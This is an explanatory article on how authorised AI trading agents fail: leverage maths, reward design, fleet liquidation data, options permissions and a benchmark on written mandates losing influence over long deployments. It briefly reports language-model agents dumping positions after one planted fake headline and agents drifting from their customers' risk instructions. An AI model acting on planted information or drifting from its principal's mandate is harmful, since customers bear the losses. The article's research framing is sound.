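# How Authorised Trading Agents Fail: Harmful Strategies, Classification, Investigation and Responsibility

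## Trading agents, their permissions and what counts as working correctly

A trading agent is software that decides on and places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Banks and trading firms have used such software for decades, mostly programs that follow rules written in advance. Since about 2022, researchers have also built trading agents on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. American brokerages began offering these agents to ordinary customers in the spring of 2026.

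A trading agent can hold valid credentials and run code without a defect, and still borrow too much, distort prices, break market rules or sell into a falling market alongside thousands of similar agents. When an automated account loses a lot of money, people tend to suspect a bug or a stolen password, but neither is necessarily the cause.

### Orders, positions and borrowed money

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A small one might look like this:

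| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.10 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.05 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 400 |

A market order trades at once, at whatever prices are available in the order book. A market order to buy 300 shares takes the 100 at $10.02 and then 200 of those at $10.05, for an average of $10.04. The order's price impact is the resulting three-cent rise in the lowest price on offer, from $10.02 to $10.05.

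A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. If only 100 shares are for sale at $10.02 or less, a limit order to buy 300 at $10.02 buys those 100 immediately. The order for the other 200 stays in the order book until someone sells at that price or the trader cancels it.

A trader's position is what they hold as a result of their trades. A trader who buys 300 shares at $10.04 has a long position and gains $138 if the price reaches $10.50. A trader who instead sells 300 borrowed shares at $10.04 has a short position and must buy the shares back later, so the same rise costs them $138.

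Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. A trader with $10,000 who borrows $40,000 and buys $50,000 of an asset has leverage of 5. A 1% move in the price then changes the trader's own money by 5%. A 4% fall costs $2,000 and leaves a $48,000 position backed by $8,000 of the trader's own money, so leverage rises to 6 without any new order.

The trader's own money serves as margin, a cushion that protects the lender. Brokers set a minimum, the maintenance margin, as a share of the position's value. If the cushion shrinks to that minimum and the trader adds no money, the broker closes the position by force, which traders call liquidation. With starting leverage *L* and maintenance margin *m*, liquidation comes when the price has fallen by

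*d* = (1 − *mL*) / (*L*(1 − *m*)).

If *m* is 10%, the price has to fall 44% before the broker sells a position held at 2 times leverage. At 5 times, a fall of 11.1% is enough, and the trader keeps about $4,400 of the original $10,000. This assumes the broker can sell at the trigger price. If the market reopens 25% lower after a closure, the position at 5 times leverage loses $12,500 and the trader may owe $2,500.

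### Three kinds of agent

The oldest kind of trading agent follows fixed rules, such as buying $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% or more in a day. The same inputs always give the same result. The brokerage Public offers a newer version. According to its help page *Agents*, a customer types a plan in plain English and approves the resulting workflow, which then runs the same way every time. The chat that builds the workflow is not deterministic, however, so two customers who type the same sentence could be shown different rules to approve.

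Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a written reward. The designer describes the situation at time *t* as a state *s* (recent prices, cash, the current position), lets the program choose an action *a* (buy, sell or hold, and how much), and scores the outcome with a number *r*, for instance the change in the account's value since the previous step. The program's policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training runs the policy through historical or simulated markets many times and adjusts it to raise

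*J*(π) = E[ Σ γ^*t* *r*_*t* ],

the expected sum of rewards, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the program how to trade. If a tactic raises the reward, training strengthens it, whether or not the designer had thought of it. A firm can freeze the policy after training or let it keep learning from live trades.

In the third kind of agent, a language model decides what to do. Robinhood, a brokerage, defines its agent as a language model together with tools that connect it to the company's trading infrastructure. A tool is a function, such as fetching a price or placing an order, that the model calls by writing out the function's name and inputs. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes the usual cycle. The software gathers prices, news and stored notes on earlier trades. The model reasons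 about this information and chooses an action, an execution module turns the action into an order, and the result feeds into the next cycle. An instruction in ordinary language replaces the rule or reward used in the other kinds of agent. This makes the agent easy to set up but leaves a good deal open to interpretation.

In practice, these kinds of agent overlap. Public uses a language model to write a fixed rule, and Xia and colleagues count reinforcement learning among the ways to adapt language-model agents. Their survey also gives a reason to be careful with published profits. It found explicit transaction costs for only 47 of the 80 systems that researchers had tested through a full cycle of trading, mostly on past or simulated data.

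### Who uses them in late 2026

The retail products arrived within a few months of each other. Public began rolling out Agents on 31 March 2026, Robinhood opened Agentic Trading on 27 May, Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June and SoFi launched Composer late that month, according to *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) by the financial comparison site Finder. Finder added Webull to the list in *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026).

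The first version of Robinhood's trading-agent product let customers connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other services. Public built its agents into its own platform. Coinbase's tool is for crypto. SoFi's Composer automates a strategy that AI helps to write. According to Finder's summary, Composer's disclosures treat every trade as the customer's own decision.

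Robinhood has published the most about how many customers use trading agents. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app for people with no technical background, and reported that customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts since May. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that roughly 29 million customers would get access. A month later, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that agentic accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 an account, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform.

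Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which includes looking up prices and balances. Roberts misreported this widely quoted figure as the number of times agents were "transacting" on the platform. Across 150,000 accounts, it comes to about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for software that keeps checking quotes but would be extraordinary as a count of trades.

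Not every agentic account trades unattended. Robinhood's in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Finder describes another broker's product in which every order needs manual confirmation. Software that needs approval for each trade is an assistant rather than a trading agent in the strict sense, so 150,000 is probably an upper bound on the number of Robinhood accounts that ran without supervision in September.

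Professional firms look more cautious, at least with the newer technology. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was an industry standards body's review that gives practitioners' own view, so her statement rests largely on what firms report about themselves. It also does not cover the older rule-following algorithms, which have handled a large share of trading on major exchanges for many years.

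### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a customer connects a language model to Robinhood and tells it to buy $200 of Ford stock whenever the price drops 2% in a day, without asking first. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools the model can call. One returns live quotes and the previous closing price for up to 20 stocks. The model calls it and finds Ford down 2.3%. Another returns the account's buying power. A third simulates the order and returns any warnings, and a fourth places it. The warnings go to the model, so if the customer has waived approval, a person may see them only after the order is placed.

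The order then reaches the broker's systems, where ordinary code checks that the request carries a valid credential, that the account may trade this stock and has enough money, and that the order is below any size cap. American securities rules require brokers with direct access to an exchange to run such checks automatically and to block orders that exceed preset credit or size thresholds. These are hard limits because they apply regardless of what the model writes.

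An order that passes goes to an exchange, or to a dealer that fills retail orders itself. On an exchange, software matches it against the order book, best price first and, at equal prices, usually the oldest order first. The broker receives a report of the trade and updates the account. Trades in American shares settle one business day later. A clearing house works out what each broker owes the others, and cash and shares change hands. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* warns customers that nobody can cancel or reverse a transaction after execution.

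An agent's protection therefore depends on the controls between the model and the market. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic designs for language-model traders, 7 of them with public code. None of the 7 enforced a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) or a cap on position size outside the model. None contained code to send real orders either, so anyone who deploys one has to build that part and could add limits there, but may not.

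### What a credential establishes

Software uses a credential to prove its right to access an account. The credential is often an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands a service accepts from other programs.) Robinhood and others instead have the customer log in and approve the connection, which gives the agent's platform a token that serves the same purpose.

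A valid credential shows that a request comes from software the account holder has authorised. It also carries a scope, the list of actions it permits. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the dedicated agentic account. The customer can therefore ordinarily lose no more than what they moved into that account. Some brokers allow narrower scopes, such as read-only access or a list of approved stocks.

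An agent's permissions reveal little about how well it trades. An agent capped at $500 per order can still trade $50,000 by placing 100 orders, and the cap does not limit the position those orders add up to. A valid credential also does not show that a trade fits what the customer asked for, that the customer understood the strategy, or that the trade is lawful. For example, a spoofing order, which a trader places to mislead others and intends to cancel, carries the same valid token as an honest order.

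The contracts confirm that nobody at the broker examines these questions for each trade. Under Public's agreement, a customer who activates an agent authorises the broker to carry out its instructions "without further inquiry", and the broker gives no advance notice of individual trades. Members of Congress led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in June 2026. Their letter cited disclosures in which platforms say they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect. Under the same contracts, the customer bears the losses.

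### Correct code and harmful trades

Programmers use "correct" in a narrow sense. A specification gives a set *S*(*x*) of acceptable outputs for every input *x*, and a program *P* is correct if *P*(*x*) belongs to *S*(*x*) for every *x*. A correct program therefore meets requirements on risk and legality only if the specification includes them.

A program can correctly follow the rule about buying $100 after every 2% fall and still make purchases that aren't sensible. If a stock falls 2% a day for 30 trading days, it loses 45% of its value, and the program buys it 30 times. The customer has then spent $3,000 on shares now worth about $2,270, yet no test of the program against its specification would find anything wrong.

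The word covers less of the system for the other two kinds of agent. Engineers can check that a reinforcement-learning agent's training code computes the reward as written, but the trained policy has only a score, with no specification to check it against. With a language model, they can check that the tools around it work, for example that a request for 50 shares sends an order for 50 shares, but that check doesn't cover which request the model makes.

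An example agent has $10,000 in its account, the instruction "grow the account and avoid large losses", and permission to use up to 5 times leverage. The broker liquidates at a 10% maintenance margin, as in the calculation above. American rules generally limit retail customers to about 2 times leverage when they buy ordinary shares, so this agent would trade something like perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Robinhood announced these for its American customers in September, but according to Finder, Robinhood's agents cannot yet trade futures. Crypto exchanges outside the United States have long let software trade perpetual futures with an API key.

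This account can lose half its money in several ways. The model might submit an order for a $5,000 position, and the order tool might misplace a decimal point and buy $50,000. That is a software defect, because the tool did not do what its specification required. The loss could also come from a break-in, in which a thief copies the API key and makes the account trade against his own. In that case, the agent may not have been running.

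Some real cases are hard to classify. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a crypto bot that an OpenAI employee had built days earlier, tried to send a stranger a small tip but sent its entire holdings, which it put at about a quarter of a million dollars. Finder treats this as an instruction gone wrong. If the model chose the wrong amount and the tool sent it as requested, the harm lay within the bot's authority. If the tool changed a correct amount, it was a defect. The bot's wallet would show the same transfer either way, so only a record of what the model requested can distinguish the two. Cases involving false information can also be hard to classify. All three language models that Wang and Saxena tested sold a whole position after reading one fake headline, which was meant to deceive the agent but required no access to the account, the key or the code.

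Harm within granted authority can be much simpler than that. The example agent reads some favourable news and buys $50,000 of a rising asset. The key is valid, the leverage is exactly the permitted 5 times, and the order passes the broker's check. Over the next week the price drops 11.1%, the broker liquidates the position, and about $4,400 remains. The customer had asked the agent to avoid large losses, but hadn't said how large a loss was too large, or whether 5 times leverage was meant for rare occasions or normal trading. The broker's software could check the order against the numerical leverage limit, but not against the instruction to avoid large losses.

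## How profit targets and fixed settings lead to excessive risk

The agent in the last example used all the leverage its permissions allowed. An agent that maximises expected profit has a reason to do this every time, because expected profit keeps rising with leverage even at levels where the account will most likely shrink.

### Why expected profit favours leverage

Suppose an asset earns an average of μ a year above the cost of borrowing, and its yearly return has a standard deviation (volatility) of σ. With leverage *L*, a trader expects to earn *L*μ on their own money. If μ is 5%, this is 5% a year without borrowing, 25% at 5 times leverage and 50% at 10 times, so more leverage is always better when judged by expected return alone.

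But gains and losses on an account multiply. An account that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends at 99% of its starting value. At 5 times leverage, the same two price moves produce a gain of 50% and a loss of 50%, and the account ends at 75%, although the average of the two returns is still zero. To get the long-run growth rate, take the logarithm of each period's result, which turns the multiplication into addition. For a small return *r*, ln(1 + *Lr*) is roughly *Lr* − *L*²*r*²/2, and the average of this over many periods is about

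*g*(*L*) = *L*μ − *L*²σ²/2.

Doubling the leverage doubles the expected profit and quadruples the amount that volatility takes away. Growth peaks at *L* = μ/σ² and falls to zero at twice that level. Kelly computed this optimum in 1956 and Merton gave it in this form in 1969, according to *Leverage efficiency* (2011). With μ at 5% and σ at 20%, roughly the figures for a broad stock index, the formula gives:

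| Leverage | Expected profit a year | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0% |
| 1.25 | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | −25% |

Suppose a large number of $10,000 accounts are each held at 5 times leverage for ten years. If returns follow a normal distribution and no broker liquidates any account, the average final balance is about $122,000, but the median is about $820. Only about one account in five ends with more than it started with, and a few very large gains pull up the average. A program that maximises expected profit is maximising this average, but its owner has only one account, which would probably lose money.

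Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, derives the formula by comparing growth averaged over many imagined accounts with growth over time in one of them. He warns that the formula overstates how much leverage is sensible, because it assumes that the trader knows μ and σ exactly, readjusts the position continuously at no cost and pays no premium on borrowed money. For figures close to those of the S&P 500 index, the formula gives an optimal leverage of 1.54, but Peters guesses that the real optimum is near 1.

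The Sharpe ratio, a common safety check, does not detect excessive leverage. It divides an investment's average return above the riskless rate by its volatility, and leverage multiplies both equally, so the ratio stays the same. Every row of the table, including the one that loses money, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.25.

### What designers reward

If a reinforcement-learning agent's reward is the change in the account's dollar value, training searches for the policy with the highest expected profit. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of the account's value instead produces an agent that maximises long-run growth, at least in the markets it trained on.

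Many designers keep profit in the reward and subtract penalties for risk. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) describes a currency-trading agent whose reward has 11 components. Profit after costs has a weight of 1.00, while penalties for drawdown and for heavy use of margin have weights of 0.05 each. The components have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how strong the penalties are. But an agent trained this way will still borrow heavily if it finds a tactic whose profit outweighs the penalties. This agent's software also checks margin and leverage before each trade, and those checks don't depend on how the reward weighs profit against risk.

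The agent in *PPO-HRAP* (2026) has a drawdown penalty that grows when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American stocks, rises above its recent average. This accounts for the greater risk of holding the same position in a turbulent market. However, the penalty shapes the policy only during training. Once the agent is trading, the software logs the reward but no longer updates the policy, so the agent's caution in a new crisis depends on what it learned from earlier ones.

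Language-model agents differ in that no one gives them a number to maximise while they trade. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models through three periods of the American stock market, with a prompt that specified no trading style and an account that could not borrow. The agents were fairly cautious, holding 57% of their money in stocks on an average day during the 2026 rally and 44% during the 2022 bear market. So language models do not automatically take all the risk available to them, but people can still introduce excessive risk through the settings they give agents and the way they choose between agents.

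### Choosing the agent with the best recent profit

Choosing an agent by looking only at the highest returns favours volatile strategies, even if every agent follows its instructions. Suppose 100 strategies have no skill and their yearly returns average zero, but half have a volatility of 10% and half have a volatility of 40%. After a year, the best low-volatility strategy will typically be up by about 22% and the best high-volatility one by about 90%. High-volatility strategies will usually fill both the top ten and the bottom ten places.

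A longer record is only of limited help. Peters estimates that an investment's trend takes σ²/*g*² to outweigh its random fluctuations, which is 44 years for the unleveraged asset in the table above.

*Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested how people respond to a ranking by profit. In the experiment, 176 students in Heidelberg chose among four assets, ranging from a safe one to one that had a 4% chance in each period of crashing to half its starting price, or an 80% chance over the full 40 periods. Everyone chose twice. Before the second choice, some students saw a list of earlier participants ranked by profit, and some of those students could also copy a person on the list with one click.

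Among the students who saw no list, 32% chose the riskiest asset the second time, compared with 48% of those who saw the list. When students saw the list and could also copy someone, 65% either chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had held it. Of the 17 who copied, 12 picked the top earner and 15 picked someone who had held the riskiest asset. The copiers did well, but by luck, because the top earner unexpectedly switched to a safer asset that then performed well. The students were choosing among people rather than software, but a ranking of agents by profit would create much the same temptation.

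Wang's benchmark provides direct evidence that recent returns are a poor guide to an agent's skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. Wang also split each return into the part that came from exposure to the market and to common styles of stock, such as growth stocks, and a remainder that could reflect skill. The remainder was not statistically significant in any of 91 runs, and the exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. A customer who picks last year's best performer may be picking the agent that held the most stock in a rising market.

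### When the market changes and the setting does not

The leverage that maximises long-run growth depends on volatility, σ, which can double within weeks. Suppose a customer sets leverage to 1.25, the growth-maximising level when μ is 5% and σ is 20%. If volatility then rises to 40%, the growth-maximising level drops to 0.31, and keeping leverage at 1.25 gives a long-run growth rate of −6.25% a year. The agent is now taking more risk than the customer wanted, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

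A limit on each holding can become inadequate in a similar way, because a portfolio's risk also depends on how closely its holdings move together. With ten equal holdings that each have a volatility of 20%, the portfolio's volatility is 10.6% if the correlation between them is 0.2. If the correlation rises to 0.8, as can happen in a crisis, the portfolio's volatility is 18.1%. A language model may not account for this when it chooses positions. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had models allocate money among 51 American stocks over 40 hourly decisions. The models justified large positions in closely linked stocks with reasons about the individual companies, and separate risk-control code had to cut those positions back. The test covered roughly one trading week, so it shows that models can overlook the links between stocks but not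 how much money this would lose over time.

One remedy is to set leverage to a target volatility divided by the market's current volatility. For instance, an agent that targets 25% volatility for its account would cut its leverage from 1.25 to 0.625 when the market's volatility doubles from 20% to 40%. But the agent then sells after the turbulence has started, and if many agents sell on the same signal, they can deepen a crash.

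Leaving the adjustment to the model's judgement also has a drawback, because the model may be slow to buy back in after a fall. As the market fell in early 2020, Wang's agents cut their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the peak to 14% at the bottom. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%. A simple written rule worked better as a control. It required one model to keep 30% in cash whenever the benchmark's software labelled the market uncertain or hostile to risk. Average stock holdings fell by 30.3 percentage points, with lower holdings in all six paired runs, and the largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. The model only had to act on the label, because other software had already assessed the market, although even a clear rule can become less effective over a long deployment.

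### Leverage in two fleets of agents

The most detailed record of what happens to a fixed setting in use comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analyses two of its systems. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents in DX Terminal Pro traded real cryptocurrency that users had deposited. These agents swapped tokens without leverage, so the findings on leverage come from the later system, DXAP. Its agents traded perpetual futures between June and August at live prices from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Between 91 and 117 of them were active at a time, mostly in paper accounts with an imaginary $10,000.

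Users set up each agent with a written strategy and five 1-to-5 sliders for settings such as risk tolerance and trading frequency. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425, so moving it from 1 to 5 added 1.7. Differences between agents that persisted from trade to trade accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. When users specified a level of leverage in the strategy, agents followed it closely. Market conditions and recent profits had no comparable effect.

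Barton and colleagues then sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by market volatility at entry. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of the previous 24 hourly returns, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The last column below converts their figures into the number of daily standard deviations in a 20% price move.

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median leverage | Liquidation rate | Size of a 20% move (daily standard deviations) |
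|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 13 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 5.0 | 2.2% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 5.0 | 4.6% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 5.0 | 3.9% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 121.8 | 5.0 | 3.6% | 3.4 |
| Wildest | 175.2 | 5.0 | 4.3% | 2.3 |

At 5 times leverage, a 20% move against a position wipes out the stake behind it. If hourly returns are independent, daily volatility is √24, or about 4.9, times hourly volatility. In the calmest band, daily volatility is then 1.5%, so a 20% move is about 13 standard deviations. In the wildest band, it is 8.6%, so a 20% move is only 2.3 standard deviations, and a loss that large would occur on about one day in a hundred under a normal distribution. A position with the same leverage setting of 5 can therefore be almost immune to an ordinary day's trading in the calmest band but lose its whole stake on a bad day in the wildest.

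This calculation leaves out the maintenance margin, which exchanges for perpetual futures also require, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). With the 10% margin from the earlier examples, an 11.1% move triggers liquidation, which is only 1.3 daily standard deviations in the most volatile band.

The liquidation rate rises sixfold between the calmest band and the third, then levels off. About seven positions in the calmest band were also liquidated, which should almost never happen if liquidation requires a 13-standard-deviation move. But crypto prices jump more often than a normal distribution implies, volatility can rise after entry, and some agents used more than the median leverage. Even excluding liquidations, returns worsened across the bands, with the median position losing 8.5 basis points in the calmest markets and 53.6 in the most volatile. Agents also tended to take larger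 positions in more volatile markets, whereas keeping risk constant would require smaller ones.

Each position had its own stake, so a liquidation did not usually empty the account. A typical $5,000 position at 5 times leverage had $1,000 behind it, a tenth of the starting balance. Still, the 205 liquidations were 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades.

Of those 205 liquidations, 128 came from a single configuration, agents that followed price momentum with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. This configuration accounted for 62% of the liquidations but about 11% of the positions, and its liquidation rate was about 18%, compared with about 1.4% for all other configurations. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. The slider may not be the whole cause, because users chose their own configurations, and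 those who wanted frequent trading may also have asked for more aggressive trades in their written instructions.

The figures have other limits. Most DXAP trades took place in paper accounts that charged no funding costs (the regular payments between holders of perpetual futures) and always filled orders at the current price. The simulator also liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, so the true rates would probably be higher. Nearly all active agents ran the same language model, in one kind of crypto market. The researchers built the systems they assessed, though they reported unflattering results, including that the fleet lost money and that an agent's rank in one period did not predict its rank in the next.

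### Why stating the danger did not reduce it

The laboratory tried to make its agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state their liquidation distance, the price move that would trigger liquidation, before opening a position. They did so in 45% of cases but still chose the same position sizes. Of the positions where the agent stated the distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

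Stating the liquidation distance probably did not cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think that agents with more aggressive plans were more likely to state it. But the requirement clearly failed to restrain anyone, probably because liquidation distance as a percentage depends on leverage and the margin rule. An agent at 5 times leverage will write "about 20%" whether the market is calm or volatile, so the figure does not reflect the change in risk. Even if the agent divided the distance by current volatility, it would still need a rule linking the result to order size. The users' settings largely determined leverage, and calculating the distance did not change those settings.

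Closing positions automatically at fixed limits would have helped more. Barton and colleagues compared the actual results with what would have happened if software had closed each position once the price moved 2% against it or 4% in its favour. At 5 times leverage, a 2% stop limits the loss to about 10% of the stake, unless the price jumps past it. The average result would have improved by 39 basis points per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from positions that had ended in liquidation, but the fleet would still have lost money. Protective orders also work only if they reach the exchange. During one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without them.

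### How order permissions set the worst loss

The worst possible loss also depends on the kinds of order an agent may place, and options show this most clearly. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date, while a put option gives the right to sell them. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must trade at the strike if the buyer demands it. A US contract normally covers 100 shares.

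A later survey, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), examined 26 systems that let language models trade options or advise on them. It gives the example of an agent that expects a share price to hold up. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95 and receives a net premium of $1 a share. If the share price collapses, the second put covers losses below $95, so the agent loses at most $400 per contract. With the same expectation but without the second put, it could lose about $9,900.

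| What the agent may do | Worst loss per contract |
|---|---|
| Buy options | The premium |
| Sell an option and buy a protective one | The gap between the strikes, less the premium ($400 in the example) |
| Sell a put with cash set aside to buy the shares | The strike, less the premium (about $9,900) |
| Sell a call without owning the shares | No limit, because the share price has none |

Selling unprotected options also looks attractive under the measures discussed earlier. It produces frequent small gains and rare large losses, so an agent that skips the protection will usually have a better recent record than one that pays for it. Human managers have made this mistake too. In 2018, a fund that had sold unprotected options on natural gas told roughly 290 clients that their balances were gone after an 18% price spike, and that they might also owe their broker money.

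Of the 26 systems, 14 could place orders to sell uncovered options. In 13 systems, the model itself could take positions with unlimited potential losses, and these included 6 of the 8 interfaces that brokers provide for agents. The brokers Robinhood and Alpaca do not let agents sell uncovered options. This limits the loss, although an agent that sells a cash-secured put can still lose nearly the whole strike price.

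A cap on order size does not prevent large losses. An agent limited to one contract can still sell an uncovered call with a strike of $100 for $1 a share. It loses $4,900 if the share price goes to $150 and $9,900 if it goes to $200. Four of the 13 systems exposed to unlimited losses had such a cap. A more useful hard limit computes the worst loss from all parts of the position and rejects the order if that loss is too high. Only 4 of the 22 systems that could place orders enforced this kind of limit. These counts are based on published code and documentation, and one person made most of the judgements with help from a language model. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent causing a loss.

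## How written instructions lose influence during long deployments

An instruction such as "preserve capital" matters only as far as it changes the orders the model produces, whereas a hard limit restricts those orders directly. Over weeks of trading, the model also processes a stream of prices, headlines and notes about earlier trades, which can reduce the instruction's influence.

### What the model reads before each decision

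A language model retains nothing between calls. Each time an agent has to decide, its software assembles a prompt, which is the complete text the model works from. The mandate normally sits in the system prompt, a block at the top for standing instructions. The rest of the prompt contains current prices and news, the account's cash and positions, recent trades, and any notes fetched from storage.

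*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for DX Terminal Pro, the real-money crypto fleet. The software ran each agent 12 to 15 times an hour. Before every call, it looked up the user's current settings and strategy and combined them with market data, the portfolio, recent actions and memory. The longest-running agents completed more than 6,000 of these cycles in 21 days.

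Trading agents store memory in different ways. In *INVESTORBENCH* (2024), the agent keeps notes in layers, and those in shallow layers expire sooner than those in deep ones. In Xue's experiments, the prompt included feedback on the latest decisions and a summary of the risk software's interventions over 52 steps.

Some developers keep one growing conversation, so the prompt on day 200 contains every earlier observation and reply. Others rebuild the prompt each time from current data and perhaps a short summary. The mandate's share of the prompt shrinks as a conversation grows, but stays about the same in a rebuilt prompt. For example, a 500-token mandate (a token is a word or part of one) makes up a third of a 1,500-token prompt but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token conversation.

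Developers train models to give priority to the system prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. A model bases its reply on everything in the prompt and tends to continue patterns it finds there, including its own earlier behaviour. Recent text often has a strong influence, although early text can have more. In tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, 3% of the agents' explanations mentioned the 2.3% trading fee when the sentence about it was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt. When the developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, 74% mentioned the fee.

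Developers also determine, sometimes unintentionally, which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows. In DX Terminal Pro, agents mostly followed the trading-frequency slider even when a user's written strategy demanded more trades. In the later DXAP fleet, which had the same sliders, Barton and colleagues found that written strategies routinely overrode the setting.

### An experiment on fading mandates

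In *FINPERSONA-BENCH*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) try to measure what they call mandate salience decay, the gradual loss of a mandate's influence as market information accumulates. Their agents trade one artificial stock for 200 days. The agents see the stock's price, which can move away from a hidden true value that the researchers generate. The researchers therefore know each day whether the stock is underpriced or overpriced, which nobody can know for certain in a real market.

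In the first of three constructed scenarios, a flat market, the price fluctuates around the asset's value and gives no useful signal. In the crash, the value declines for 80 days, and then the price drops to about 8% below it. In the bubble, the price follows a rising value for 80 days and then climbs far above it.

Each of 18 models, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor, with targets of holding 100%, 50% and 20% of the account in cash. In one version, the agent's profile appeared only in the system prompt, while in the other, a short reminder of the mandate also followed each day's market data. With five random seeds, this gave 270 matched pairs of runs for each scenario.

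The adherence score for the flat market is the average distance between the actual cash share *C*_*t* and the target *C**:

*MAS* = (1/*T*) Σ |*C*_*t* − *C**|.

A score of 0 means the agent was on target every day. Take a conservative agent over four days:

| Day | Cash share | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 70% | 100% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |

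The gaps add up to 0.8, so the score is 0.2. An agent that held 80% in cash on all four days would also score 0.2, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the agent was drifting.

For the crash, the researchers measured the largest drawdown, and for the bubble, how often the agent's action made sense given the hidden value.

| Scenario | Measure | Profile only | With daily reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
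| Flat | Average gap from target cash share | 0.391 | 0.342 |
| Crash | Largest drawdown | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Actions consistent with hidden value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Reminders helped in the flat market and the crash but hurt in the bubble, and all three differences were statistically significant. The main evidence for gradual fading comes from the crash, where the difference in cumulative drawdown between the two versions was 4.4 times as large in the last 50 days as in the first 50.

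The effect of reminders varied widely between models. In the crash, the difference in favour of reminders was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six of the 18 models did worse with reminders, most of all the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, at 59%. A smaller calibration experiment with three models found a significant difference at 200 days in only two of nine combinations of model and scenario.

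The agent's profile mattered even more. In the flat market, reminders brought conservative agents closer to their target in 17 of 18 models, but moved aggressive agents further away in 16 of 18, widening the gap by up to 156%. The aggressive reminder told the agent to buy if the trend was up, sell if it broke and "CHASE THE BIG WINS". A flat market has no real trend, so an agent that obeys the reminder trades on noise. The score counts this as a departure from the mandate, though the agent is arguably following the reminder.

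To check whether any text in that position would have the same effect, Safder and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a legal notice of similar length as a placebo. These are its average gaps in the flat market:

| Profile | Profile only | With legal notice | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |

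For the conservative and aggressive agents, the notice had little effect compared with the reminders, so the reminders' content probably matters more than their position.

### Fading instruction or accumulating trades?

Safder and colleagues attribute the widening gap to market context that builds up and outweighs the mandate. But this explanation doesn't fit their description of the baseline agent, which they call stateless. In their formula, each action depends only on the system prompt and that day's observation. An appendix lists the observation's contents as the price, moving averages, momentum indicators, trading volume, valuation ratios, a news score and expected volatility, with no earlier messages or decisions. One agent cites the exact value of its holdings in its explanation, so the prompt evidently also included the portfolio.

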